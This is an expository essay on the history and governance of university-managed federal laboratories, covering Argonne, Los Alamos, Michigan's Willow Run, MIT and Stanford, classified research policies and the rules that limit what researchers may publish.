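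The government kept control of the program. At first Argonne concentrated on basic research, but at the start of 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked it to become a main center for developing nuclear reactors. Argonne agreed, which required larger buildings than planned and soon brought in work on naval reactors.

The other universities wanted more say, and in 1965 the government, the University of Chicago and a new Argonne Universities Association entered into a three-party contract. Chicago operated the laboratory and the association of 30 research universities managed it, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *Argonne Universities Association Archives, 1945-82* (1983). The distinction between operating and managing is hard to pin down. The association appointed committees to review Argonne's divisions and programs, and the records of those reviews fill 35 boxes. The reviews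 may have given people outside the laboratory real oversight, but it is less clear whether a critical review could stop a program. In 1980, the association was still drafting a position paper on its own role. The contract ended in 1982.

Chicago faced no competition to run Argonne until 2006. Two and a half years earlier, DOE (2003) had published a commission's report on whether competition could improve science and operations at its laboratories. According to the Chicago Maroon, the university feared losing Argonne to Lockheed Martin, Bechtel or Battelle, a nonprofit research organization that runs several laboratories, and spent millions of dollars on its bid. It recruited Northwestern University, the University of Illinois and two engineering firms, Jacobs and BWX Technologies, as partners. It also had to overcome its safety record, since in March the department had reprimanded Argonne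 for nuclear safety violations going back to 1999.

No one else bid, as Photonics Media's *UChicago Inks $2.5B Deal to Retain Argonne Control* (2006) reported. But the university had prepared as if it might lose, so the competition probably still got the department a better offer. On October 1, 2006, the contract passed to UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company the university owns. The university's president, Paul Alivisatos, now chairs the company's board.

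The Maroon put the management fee at just under $6 million a year, or at most 1.2% of a budget of around $500 million. Photonics Media gave the maximum performance payment as $5.3 million on a projected budget of $508 million, or about 1%. The university and its partners also promised $15.5 million over the five years, mainly for joint appointments and scientific institutes at Argonne. That was more than half of the fees for those years, which would have totaled just under $30 million at the Maroon's figure. Chicago evidently wanted the laboratory for reasons other than the fee. More than 100 people held joint appointments at Argonne and the university, which said the connection helped it recruit faculty.

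The fee has hardly changed since, though the budget has doubled. For fiscal 2025 the company earned $6 million, or 94% of the available fee, and missed out on about $400,000, according to WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026). DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management* puts the budget at more than $1 billion a year, so the fee is less than 0.6% of it.

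The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* lists the grades behind that payment, on a scale where a B+ is a pass. Its *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2024 Report Card* lists the previous year's grades.

| What the department graded | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and productivity of research | A | A |
| Building and running research facilities | A- | A- |
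| Managing projects and programs | A- | A- |
| Contractor's leadership | A- | B+ |
| Environment, safety and health | B | B+ |
| Business systems | B+ | A- |
| Maintenance and infrastructure | B+ | A- |
| Security and emergency management | B+ | A- |

Argonne's safety grade rose to a pass in a year when the evaluators also reported several serious incidents with reactive chemicals. The laboratory had also understated the contents of a radioactive waste shipment, and it suspended waste shipments pending a review. The evaluators may have been rewarding managers' response, but outsiders can learn little about what happened from the letter grade alone.

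The company earned all 15 possible extra years, according to DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*, so its contract ran for the full two decades. The University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC* reports that the department renewed the contract in July 2026 for five years from October 1. Neither it nor ExchangeMonitor's *DOE extends Univ. of Chicago contract at Argonne National Lab* (2026) mentions a rival bidder.

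### The University of California and Los Alamos

In 1943, the University of California agreed to hold the contract for a laboratory in New Mexico, though the government barely explained what the laboratory was for. The university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, once speculated in public that the scientists might be working on "a death ray", according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018). The regents knew little more, although the university's finance officer had learned about the bomb.

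Sproul expected the work to end with the war. In 1946 he said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". The Army asked the university to stay until a civilian agency could take over, and by then the Cold War had begun. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded Sproul and the regents to continue, and in 1952 the university added a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California.

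For about three decades the university and the government treated the arrangement as a partnership. The government set the priorities and supplied the budget, while the university employed the staff and gave the laboratories wide freedom in how they worked. The university took only a modest fixed payment, which let it describe the job as public service. The government could still act alone, as it did when it chose the first postwar director of Los Alamos without consulting the university.

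In 1970 the faculty made the first thorough review of the university's management of the laboratories. A committee under Paul Zinner, a political scientist, called that management "nominal", the regents' role "largely ornamental", and the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". All but one of its members still thought the relationship acceptable in principle. They wanted a smaller share of weapons research and much stronger oversight, and they were more troubled by the university's failure to lead the laboratories than by the weapons work. The regents responded by appointing two committees to advise on the quality and breadth of the research. These committees gave the university better information about its laboratories but had no power to stop a project.

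Opposition hardened as the contracts came up for renewal around 1990. In 1989 a faculty committee under Malcolm Jendresen called on the university to withdraw from nuclear weapons work altogether, which no other faculty report had done. Before the regents' vote, Clemmitt reported in *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs* that six of the eight members of a faculty committee, apparently the same one, had voted to sever ties with the laboratories. A faculty poll in 1990 also went against the laboratories. That May, even the university president's advisory committee on the laboratories doubted that the university would take on such a job if it were starting afresh.

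The regents chose to renew anyway. By June 1991 they had reaffirmed an "earlier stated intention to renew" if the two sides could agree on terms. They added the condition that they would negotiate but not bid against competitors.

The new 1992 contracts changed the relationship more than the faculty's objections had. The department wanted to pay a larger fee that depended on performance, because this would give it more leverage. The regents heard in 1991 that this was how the government treated a defense contractor. They accepted a version in which the university proposed the performance standards and the department had to approve them. In practice, Pelfrey writes, the department often ignored every evaluation except its own. The university also created a much larger council to oversee the laboratories, and the staff handling them in the president's office eventually grew from a manager and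 a secretary to more than 20 people.

The extra oversight did not extend to the most sensitive matters. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, knew for a year that the FBI suspected one of his weapons scientists, Wen Ho Lee, of spying for China, but the FBI forbade him to tell anyone else at the university. The university's president, Richard Atkinson, learned of the suspicion about a day before the *New York Times* reported Lee's dismissal in March 1999. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information, and the judge who freed him said that the government's conduct had embarrassed the nation.

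Purchasing scandals followed in 2002. Los Alamos managers had left more than 250 audit recommendations untouched, and they fired two employees who had contacted the department about irregularities. A year of audits, covering 170,000 transactions, found only $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in questionable ones, but the political damage was much greater. In April 2003 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, long one of the university's strongest supporters, endorsed an open competition.

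The department told bidders that they would need a partner to run the business side, and it raised the fee to attract companies. In 2004 the faculty backed continued management by three to one, but only about a quarter supported sharing it with industry. The university bid with Bechtel and two other firms and won the contract. Their partnership took over Los Alamos in 2006, ending the university's 63 years of sole control.

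The NNSA ended the partnership's contract early after a series of safety and management failures, according to ExchangeMonitor, although options could have extended it into 2026. Triad National Security, LLC has run the laboratory since November 1, 2018. Its three members, all nonprofit or public bodies, are Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, which own it equally, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reported that a University of California executive called removing the profit motive key to the university's place in the new team. Triad's contract runs to October 31, 2028, under an extension described in Texas A&M's *Feds Extend Management Contract For Los Alamos National Lab* (2022).

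Triad earned a rating of "Very Good" and 89% of its award fee for fiscal 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The agency tied $9,960,423 of the fee to performance on nuclear weapons work, three and a half times the $2,845,836 it tied to advancing science and technology. Triad earned 90% of the weapons amount and 98% of the science amount. The science goal included AI partnerships with the University of Michigan, Purdue University and the chipmaker NVIDIA. On weapons, Triad carried out only five of ten planned experiments at one major test facility, and part of the explanation is redacted in the public version of the report.

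### Does a university manager protect scientific judgment?

Between 1975 and 1992, two presidents of the University of California, David Saxon and David Gardner, gave the standard defense of university management of nuclear weapons laboratories. They argued that elected officials decide whether the country needs nuclear weapons, and that a university can make sure those officials get honest scientific advice. In their view, a company that depends on government business might tell officials what they want to hear, because it has more to lose than a university.

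The Lee affair is the best evidence for this. In 1999 the secretary of energy, Bill Richardson, wanted Browne to fire several employees, including a former director of the laboratory. Richardson could not simply remove laboratory scientists himself, because they worked for the university. He invited Browne to breakfast in Santa Fe, arrived with television crews and demanded the dismissals on camera. Browne refused. Atkinson then appointed an independent panel on the three university employees the department wanted disciplined, and settled on penalties ranging from letters of reprimand to restrictions on their work.

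That was a real protection, but the dispute was about security, not a scientific finding that the government disliked. Any contractor that employs its own staff could also refuse to fire them, though it is unclear whether a company would have stood up to Richardson in the same way.

The physicist Walter Kohn, one of the six faculty members who voted to cut the university's ties to the laboratories, thought that defenders of the ties had never proved their case. He told Clemmitt that nobody had documented more open discussion at Los Alamos and Livermore than at laboratories under other managers, and that there were "flagrant cases where freedom of expression was denied". Sandia, a weapons laboratory managed by a company, would be the obvious comparison, but Pelfrey does not make it. She wrote her history at Berkeley for the university's 150th anniversary and is broadly sympathetic to the university.

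The other criticism was that the university lent its name to a program it did not control. Zinner's committee had complained that the university went along with the government's weapons policy without raising the objections that an academic institution should. In 1995 a federal task force concluded that the government so dominated its contractors that it was virtually operating the laboratories itself. Ronald Brady, the university's chief negotiator, conceded in an oral history that "We don't decide to build nuclear weapons". He wanted the government to say which weapons it needed and then let the scientists build them without interference.

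Both sides largely agreed about who controlled the program, but they disagreed about whether control over staff and methods was enough to justify the university lending its name. The record supports a modest version of the defenders' claim, that a university employer can shield scientists from political pressure on their jobs. It does not show that the university gave the country better or franker advice about weapons. Even the modest version has probably weakened since 2006, because the contract now belongs to a company that the university owns equally with two others, and the university's president could no longer settle a dispute like Richardson's alone.

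### Three university-run defense centers

The Defense Department has similar arrangements with three large university centers, and in these a single university is still in charge.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory under a contract with the Air Force. MIT recovers its costs but takes no fee, an arrangement closer to the wartime principle of "no gain, no loss" than those at Argonne and Los Alamos today. A committee of senior Pentagon officials reviews the laboratory's program every year. Lincoln's best-known public work on AI is the "AI Accelerator", which MIT and the Air Force started in 2019. Laboratory staff, campus researchers and military personnel work together on it, and MIT presents it as fundamental research with both military and civilian uses.

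Johns Hopkins University owns the Applied Physics Laboratory through a limited liability company with its own board of managers. The laboratory is a university-affiliated research center sponsored mainly by the Navy. In its public statements on AI, the laboratory stresses "assured autonomy", or ways to establish that a machine acting without constant human control will behave safely and reliably. It founded an institute on the subject with the university's engineering school.

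Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute as part of the university. Like Lincoln, the institute is a federally funded research and development center, and its sponsor is the Pentagon's research and engineering office. It set up an AI division in 2021. The institute says it aims to make AI engineering a proper discipline, with methods for building systems that are secure, scalable and suited to their users. It also runs a team that responds to security flaws and incidents involving AI.

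## University-run weapons laboratories and why many were given up

The government owned Los Alamos and Argonne, and the universities only managed them. After the Second World War, several universities also owned weapons laboratories, often away from the main campus. The universities employed the staff and relied on military contracts to fund the work. A university that owned its laboratory could sell it or make it independent, and around 1970 many did.

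The government and the universities had both gained from the arrangement. Rohde (2026) writes in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs* that scientists wary of government laboratories were more willing to work for a university, while the need for contracts kept the laboratory responsive to the military. Henry Smyth, a physicist at the Atomic Energy Commission, boasted that the government got "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders". The universities got money, expensive equipment and classified knowledge. Rohde, a historian at the University of Michigan, was arguing against the university's planned computing center with Los Alamos.

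Vannevar Bush's wartime contracts had made these partnerships possible. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994) describes his disappointment at their uncontrolled growth and at the failure of civilian oversight.

### Willow Run

During World War II, Ford built B-24 bombers at Willow Run, an airfield and factory complex about 15 miles from Ann Arbor. In 1946 the federal government sold the complex to the University of Michigan for $1. In return, the university was to use it for military research.

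Two Michigan engineering professors, William Dow and Emerson Conlon, approached Air Force scientists with a proposal for a defense against ballistic missiles, according to a University of Michigan history page. The resulting contract, Project Wizard, launched the laboratory. By 1959 more than 700 people worked at Willow Run, most of them on classified projects, the student newspaper, The Michigan Daily, reported. At first the university did not let the laboratory's researchers join the faculty, because it wanted to keep secret military work separate from teaching.

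From 1950 the laboratory worked with Boeing on BOMARC, a missile for shooting down bombers. The missile's name came from Boeing and the Michigan Aeronautical Research Center, the laboratory's name at the time. The university's scientists worked on the guidance system and ground equipment. In 1953 the laboratory began Project Michigan, a long Army program on battlefield surveillance by radar, infrared and other sensors.

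The published sums for these contracts vary a good deal.

| Work | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BOMARC, 1956 | $9 million | Rohde |
| Project Michigan, 1959 | $9 million | Rohde |
| Project Michigan, by 1963 | $28 million | Rohde |
| Project Michigan, one year's spending in the early or mid-1960s | Almost $3.7 million | The Michigan Daily |
| Project Michigan, about 1967 | $2.5 million | The Michigan Daily |
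| Project Michigan, 13 years to about 1967 | $70 million | The Michigan Daily, quoting a former director |

The $28 million may be the value of contracts that ran for several years. If it was the project's income for 1963 alone, it was more than seven times the annual spending the newspaper reported for about that time.

A committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed Willow Run's contracts and results. This gave the university real oversight, more than the University of Chicago's leaders seem to have had over the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory. Disclosure was much weaker. The university compiled a list of its research contracts every quarter, but Willow Run's director would not release his laboratory's entries and offered his own list instead. Project titles could also be uninformative. The Michigan Daily found that "Passive Lopair Support Studies", a Navy project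 worth $48,731, was about detecting chemical weapons.

### A committee that could not justify the laboratory

In 1949 the director of the Willow Run laboratory complained that it added nothing to the university's teaching. Professors took little interest in its applied work, and its staff had low morale and often left.

During the 1950s the university's leaders asked a committee of science and engineering professors to assess the laboratory. The committee considered whether a university should do research that its faculty would not ordinarily choose and hire scientists who would never teach. Its members could not "agree on any basic justification" for the weapons work, even though scientists and engineers were the people on campus most likely to see its value.

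They briefly considered giving up the laboratory but, by Rohde's account, decided the money was too good to lose. They recommended strengthening Willow Run's ties to the campus instead. The university gave a few of the laboratory's researchers joint appointments and set aside $250,000, about 5% of the Project Michigan contract, for grants to professors. The grants paid for basic research with "possible applications to combat surveillance", including work on turbulence, semiconductors and radar noise.

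In the 1960s, Willow Run's managers were still warning that the laboratory's distance from the campus made it hard to recruit good scientists and was lowering the quality of its research.

### The 1968 rules

The Vietnam War made an already awkward arrangement publicly controversial. Willow Run's specialists in sound and ground vibration had developed technology that American forces used to detect guerrillas, and some staff traveled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the military in the field. Kennedy (1967) reported in *Secret Research Bill Before LSA Faculty* that members of the university's largest college considered a resolution deploring secret contracts in November 1967.

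After the university's projects in Southeast Asia came to light, the faculty's representative body, the Senate Assembly, appointed a group under the chemist Robert Elderfield to study research policy. The faculty and the regents approved new rules in 1968. The Michigan Daily's *Locking the files on research* (1970) lists four:

1. The university would not accept a contract whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people.
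2. It would not accept a contract that stopped it from disclosing the contract's existence or the sponsor's identity.
3. It had to be free to disclose the purpose and scope of the research.
4. It would accept classified research only if the work would contribute significantly to knowledge or improve the research capability of the investigator or the unit.

Rohde describes the fourth rule as a limit on contracts that required a sponsor's approval before publication, and mentions only the exception for contributions to knowledge. The rule also had a second, much looser exception for projects that improved a laboratory's ability to do research, which almost any well-funded project does.

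A committee of eight professors and three graduate students applied the rules. Its members came from fields as distant as dentistry, music and Romance languages, and they did not need security clearances. The chairman said they still got enough information. One member directed a campus laboratory that did classified work, and he abstained on his own projects. By March 1970 the committee had approved 118 of the 119 proposals it had considered.

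Rohde writes that Willow Run's contracts "did not meet the bar", but this is hard to reconcile with those approvals. The committee may have had more influence than its votes suggest, because managers had to approve a proposal before the committee saw it. One manager said that they had begun to avoid work close to military operations. But Geoffrey Norman, the vice president for research, who could overrule the committee, thought the rules had made little difference because little of the earlier work had been improper.

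Much depended on how people interpreted the word "purpose". When the committee discussed a project for the Army's tank command, a member named Knox objected that it would make weapons more effective and so broke the first rule. According to minutes quoted by The Michigan Daily, the researcher conceded that the results could help detect enemy vehicles but said that this was not the mission of the research. Under this reading, the rule barred work on a bomb but allowed work on a sensor that helped someone aim it. Others argued that the Defense Department drew on all kinds of knowledge, secret and open, when it developed weapons.

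### How Michigan gave up the laboratory

By 1971 many professors wanted a stricter policy. About 60 had protested with a sit-in and a fast, and that fall the Senate Assembly voted to bar all federal research with classified results (Robinson, 1972, *the big 'U' and the big war*). President Robben Fleming and several regents wanted an exception for Willow Run, which held most of the classified contracts. Its share of the university's classified projects was 88% according to the Michigan Daily's *Research proposal* (1971) and 90% according to Robinson's *'U' officials recommend amended research plan* (1972). Barkin's *Why hasn't Willow Run run?* (1972) gave 60% of classified research and did not explain the difference.

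In January 1972 the Assembly approved a version that covered secret research for companies as well as for the government. Sponsors could delay publication for up to a year, which would give companies time to seek patents. The regents rejected this plan in February and passed over a weaker one from the university's executives. They wanted Willow Run gone by the end of the year. One regent, Paul Brown, asked why the university needed a policy if it would soon have hardly any classified research, according to The Michigan Daily's *'U' faculty responds to regents* (1972). In March the regents approved the one-year limit for federal classified research but exempted research for companies and everything at Willow Run.

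The regents thus protected the laboratory from the new rules until it could leave. Fleming wanted to hand it to a nonprofit corporation that could work "without limitation on the kinds of research it could accept". William Brown, who later headed the independent laboratory, looked forward to better pay and to no longer needing the approval of university committees. He said the laboratory had lost contracts because the committees' reviews were slow.

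The university had difficulty finding a new owner for Willow Run. It had agreed to transfer the laboratory to Battelle, but a change in the tax laws ended that deal in about 1970. An independent laboratory would need a state loan to get started. Some legislators thought the university was giving in to protesters, and others wanted the state to have nothing to do with classified research. In January 1973 Willow Run became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM), a nonprofit corporation.

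The university expected to lose little money. The government paid it about $1.5 million a year in overhead for classified work, but most of that covered costs that would end with the work. The university also still owned the land and buildings it had bought for $1, and could rent them to the laboratory or sell them.

### MIT gives up one laboratory and keeps another

Charles Stark Draper, a professor at MIT, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. It designed the guidance systems for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. At the height of the Apollo program it employed more than 2,000 people, half of them on NASA contracts, according to *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's anniversary history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998).

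On March 4, 1969, students and professors stopped their research for a day to protest military work at MIT. The next month a panel began reviewing MIT's two big defense laboratories, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, had asked the panel what the laboratories meant for MIT's responsibilities in education, research and service to the nation, according to the American Institute of Physics.

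Time's *Universities* reported that every member of the panel considered Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that was past the stage of basic research, improper for a university laboratory. They disagreed about aircraft that could take off vertically. The majority defended this research because it was far from production and might also improve travel between cities. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the aircraft would mainly help governments put down insurgencies. The panel proposed a committee to screen projects, but its members would have faced the same disagreement repeatedly over whether to judge research by how close it was to a finished product or by what governments would do with that product.

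That October MIT's governing body, the Corporation, decided that the Instrumentation Laboratory should refuse weapons contracts and do more civilian research. Draper did not object to research on urban problems but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?", according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research* (1969). The newspaper reported that he had retired, but he later told the *New York Times* that he had been fired, although MIT subsequently reinstated him.

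More than 95% of the faculty then voted to keep both laboratories provisionally, on the condition that they seek money for civilian work. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969) quoted Johnson's warning that there might not be enough of this money. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that antiwar activists had obtained a memorandum by the laboratory's new director, Charles Miller, and said it proved that the conversion was a fraud, which Miller denied.

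In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory. It would keep Lincoln because research there was "not so close to the hardware", in the words of a vice president quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. The panel's majority had used much the same test, which separated early research from finished weapons regardless of whether the work was secret. The Instrumentation Laboratory took Draper's name and became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973.

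### Stanford and Chicago

Stanford faced separate disputes over its Applied Electronics Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The laboratory did classified research on campus, mainly for electronic warfare. SRI, a nonprofit that the university's trustees had founded in 1946, did contract research for the military and for companies. In April 1969 students occupied the laboratory for nine days. The faculty then acted to end classified research on campus, and the trustees decided to separate SRI from the university. SRI became independent in 1970 and continued its military work. Many of the protesters had wanted Stanford to keep SRI and control its research more tightly, but the separation ended the university's control.

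Some of Stanford's projects survived on campus because the Defense Department declassified them. The Michigan Daily reported that officials declassified some contracts without changing the work, and admitted that they had classified many of them rather arbitrarily. They removed the sensitive parts of other contracts, usually along with some of the money. Stanford's ban therefore made some research more open. Stanford's director of research said that some agencies had become reluctant to fund even unclassified work there, but were also starting to see that they needed the best universities.

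Rohde counts the University of Chicago among the universities that gave up laboratories funded by the Defense Department, but does not describe how Chicago decided to do so. Although Chicago kept Argonne, the two choices can be reconciled. If Chicago had left Argonne, the government could have appointed another manager. Argonne's focus on reactors and civilian science also made it a less obvious target for protesters than a laboratory that designed weapons.

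### Did the research end?

Most of the work at the separated laboratories continued. The Instrumentation Laboratory, now Draper Laboratory, went on designing missile guidance for the Navy, including the system for Trident, Poseidon's successor. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reported in 1980 that nuclear guidance still dominated the laboratory's work and that people at MIT still had ties to it. In 2002, according to MIT News, an MIT panel recommended against storing classified material on campus but proposed that faculty who needed it for their research use Draper's facilities.

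ERIM also kept its military contracts, though it did civilian research too, on subjects such as floods and crops. It asked the county for $3 million in tax-exempt aid, according to *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, a hostile article in the *Ann Arbor Sun*, a radical local newspaper. *Erim, University To Be Roommates?* reported that ERIM later bought a building in Ann Arbor, on a property where the university was also considering buying space. This put the institute closer to the campus than Willow Run had been. An engineering professor also took a subcontract from ERIM.

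Military research also continued on campus at Michigan, at a smaller scale and with less secrecy. In early 1972, the Cooley and Radiation engineering laboratories together had four classified contracts worth about $336,000. The *Sun*'s *Military Research* reports that little of their military work was classified by the mid-1970s, and that the university's Defense Department funding fell from $12 million a year in the mid-1960s to $3.5 million in fiscal 1974. That drop overstates how much research stopped, because part of it came from removing Willow Run from the university's accounts and part from wider trends in military spending.

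Separation did more to end Michigan's responsibility for the research than the research itself. The university's committees could no longer see or refuse ERIM's proposals, but professors no longer had to answer for a secret laboratory that most of them had never visited. Rohde argues that giving up Willow Run did not make the country more vulnerable, but this episode cannot settle that question because the military kept the laboratory and its scientists.

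In April 1987 the regents replaced the 1968 ban on research meant to kill people with a policy that allowed classified research if its purpose was "clearly in the public interest", The Michigan Daily reported. The university had about two classified projects at the time. Between 1973 and 2011, a small share of its national security research required access to classified information, according to Hu's 2019 memorandum to the regents.

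### The case for hosting classified work

Defenders of Willow Run said the university had an "inferred obligation" to help solve the country's security problems. Michigan ranked fifth among universities in defense contracts, and they feared that both the university and the country would fall behind if Michigan stopped this work. The duty to help is a serious argument in wartime, when few other institutions may have the people needed, as with the Metallurgical Laboratory. It was weaker by 1970, because if an independent corporation could take over the laboratory with its staff and contracts, the country did not need the university to own it.

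They also argued that a university would do the work better than a company because it did not need to make a profit. Willow Run is a poor example of this advantage because its researchers depended on new contracts for their jobs, much as a company's employees would, and most had no academic position to fall back on. Unlike a company, it had a university committee with the power to say no, but the committee almost never used that power.

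A third argument, supported by good evidence, was that secret contracts gave the university access to the most advanced technology. Researchers at Willow Run helped develop a kind of radar that makes detailed images from aircraft. Two of them, Emmett Leith and Juris Upatnieks, used the new laser and what they had learned about processing radar data to make practical holograms. The announcement of the University of Michigan forum *Pentagon Midwest* credits much of the university's excellence in science and engineering to its Cold War military ties.

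Rohde, who took part in that forum, replies that the university's research did not suffer when Willow Run left, and that secrecy kept some of the benefits from spreading. The military sponsors stopped the laboratory's experts from sharing their sensors with environmental scientists, who might have used them to detect oil spills or crop disease. But Charles Olson, who had spent half his time at Willow Run and became dean of Michigan's School of Natural Resources, told the *Sun* that all his Navy-funded research was unclassified. He said it had proved even more useful for finding diseased trees than for finding camouflage.

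### The case against it

The most common objection was to secrecy. At a sit-in in the late 1960s, the Michigan professor Anatol Rapoport said that a university exists to spread information, "not suppress it", according to Reynolds in *Norman Fails To Shake Classified Research Foes*. Dow, the engineer who had helped start Willow Run, replied that during the Second World War both the United States and Germany had known that bombers could confuse radar by dropping metal foil, but each had hesitated to use the trick in case the other copied it. Dow's example suggests that secrecy can be useful to a country, but Rapoport could have accepted that and still believed that secret work belonged outside universities.

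A better reply is that classified projects produced less secrecy than their critics assumed. Michigan counted a project as classified if anyone on it needed a clearance, even if all the results were open. In 1970, nine of its 42 classified contracts had entirely open results. Brown said that only about 10% of Willow Run's results were secret, but more than half of the 122 reports the laboratory sent to its sponsors in 1968 were classified. Both figures could be accurate, since reports to sponsors may contain more sensitive details than journal articles do, but the lower one is rather flattering.

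The regents were also inconsistent about secrecy. They limited how long the government could hold back results but exempted companies, which Brown considered more secretive than the Defense Department. A rule based on Rapoport's principle would have applied to companies too.

The objection about teaching applied mainly to off-campus laboratories. In 1971 only seven of Willow Run's 119 professional employees were professors at the university. The Radiation Laboratory, which was part of the engineering college, had supported as many as two dozen students, according to its director. Moving secret work onto the campus made it more useful for teaching but also exposed students to secrecy. Some graduate students had to write two versions of a thesis, a classified one for the sponsor and a public one for the degree.

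Finally, opponents held that a university shares responsibility for what the military does with its research. One laboratory director at Willow Run told the student newspaper that what the Defense Department did with the work was "their business". Another Michigan researcher pointed out that the same equations apply to sending a person to the moon and launching a nuclear missile. That argument is a reasonable defense of general research whose uses nobody can predict, but it is much less convincing for a laboratory whose staff went to Vietnam to help the military use their equipment.

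Some critics thought the money alone could compromise a university. An MIT committee formed in 1986 warned that accepting Defense Department funding might imply support for the department's policies, according to MIT News. Its example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to shoot down ballistic missiles, which sponsored a major part of Lincoln Laboratory's work. But taking an agency's money does not commit anyone to all of its policies, and many professors who opposed the Vietnam War held federal grants. The implication is stronger when a university puts its name on a whole laboratory.

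### Does military money change what scientists study?

Military funding might change even open research. The historian Paul Forman made the best-known case for this in a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. He argued that the military's needs had drawn physics after the war toward techniques and devices and away from a deeper understanding of nature. He thought physicists were fooling themselves when they believed that they were using military money to study what they wanted.

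Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 in "Cold War and Hot Physics". He agreed that the military had shaped the field but rejected the idea that it had led physics away from its true course. He argued that physics has no natural course independent of its funding, and that other patrons would have shaped it in other ways. He also argued that physicists were active partners who helped the government decide what national security required.

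The disagreement is largely about what to compare postwar physics with. Rohde, whose view is closer to Forman's, reports that by 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal money for campus research in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1960s, three-quarters of new physics PhDs had specialized in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields that security agencies funded most generously. The funding figure shows how much universities depended on these agencies. The figure for PhDs fits Forman's argument, but many students might have chosen these fields anyway because they were scientifically exciting and useful to industry.

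Grants from Project Michigan influenced how researchers at Michigan shaped and described their work. Psychologists described their laboratory studies of stress, motivation and group problem-solving as research on surveillance systems. Philosophers adapted their work on logic to suit the project. Defense officials used the phrase "painting projects blue" for presenting research so that it appeared to serve the military's needs.

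If a scientist played up the military value of his work only in the proposal, he misled the military into funding research that he would have done anyway. But a researcher who has promised results on surveillance may choose the next experiment with surveillance in mind, and so may the students in the laboratory. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Rohde cites, argues that agencies did not have to direct research in detail because they only needed to "orient scientists" toward a general problem. The Michigan philosophers seem to have changed their actual research, while some of the psychologists may have changed only how they described it.

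A university could also play down the military purpose of its work. Michigan's president, Harlan Hatcher, told the public that a Defense Department observatory the university was building in Hawaii would study "space vehicles in flight". It was built to track ballistic missiles, and staff at Willow Run joked about the official explanation.

In 1948 the university's students, alumni and regents started the Michigan Memorial-Phoenix Project, which paid for research on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its founders refused federal money because they thought it would limit openness and independence. By 1955 they had raised more than $7.4 million in mostly unrestricted gifts. The project supported cancer treatments, methods of preserving food and the bubble chamber, a particle detector that led to a Nobel Prize. This lends some support to Forman, since a patron with other aims got other research.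 The small amount raised may also help explain why so few universities followed the example, as seven years of gifts came to less than Project Michigan received in 1959 alone.

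## What university researchers may publish, and who decides

Even research funded by the Defense Department is often open. A project usually becomes restricted because the university agreed to terms such as a contract clause or a condition on the sponsor's data. In a few areas, chiefly nuclear weapons and technologies on the export control lists, the law can also restrict researchers who haven't agreed to any restrictions.

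### Five tests

To find out what a team may publish, a university's research office can ask five questions:

1. Has the government classified the work?
2. Does the work involve Restricted Data?
3. Does the contract let the sponsor approve or block publication?
4. Does the work involve controlled unclassified information?
5. Do export controls apply?

The funding agency decides whether to classify the work. It is supposed to decide before making the award, so researchers should know from the start whether their work is classified. But agencies also review existing awards and can change their decisions.

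Nuclear weapons information that counts as Restricted Data is secret without anyone deciding to classify it, even if a private person works it out without federal money, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

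Whether a contract restricts publication depends on what it lets the sponsor do with a manuscript. Many sponsors ask to read papers before publication so they can file for a patent or check for confidential data. This is usually harmless if the sponsor can only comment, but a sponsor whose approval is required can block a paper for any reason, or by never replying.

Controlled unclassified information often comes from the sponsor. An agency might give engineers a list of weak points in a military base's power supply. The engineers would have to protect the list and keep it out of their papers. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* describes how the government widened its controls on this kind of material after the terrorist attacks of 2001.

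Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department controls technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls military ones. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so a conversation in a campus laboratory can require a license. Pierce (1984) complained in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the military rules then defined technical data so broadly that it was hard to tell what they left out. A federal appeals court had remarked in 1978 that the basic principles of the diesel engine could help someone build a military truck, which was on the list of controlled items.

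### How one clause can change a project

The export rules largely exempt the results of fundamental research, and universities with many foreign students depend on this exemption. But a project can stop qualifying as fundamental research if the university accepts limits on publishing the results or on foreign nationals' access to the work, according to Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021).

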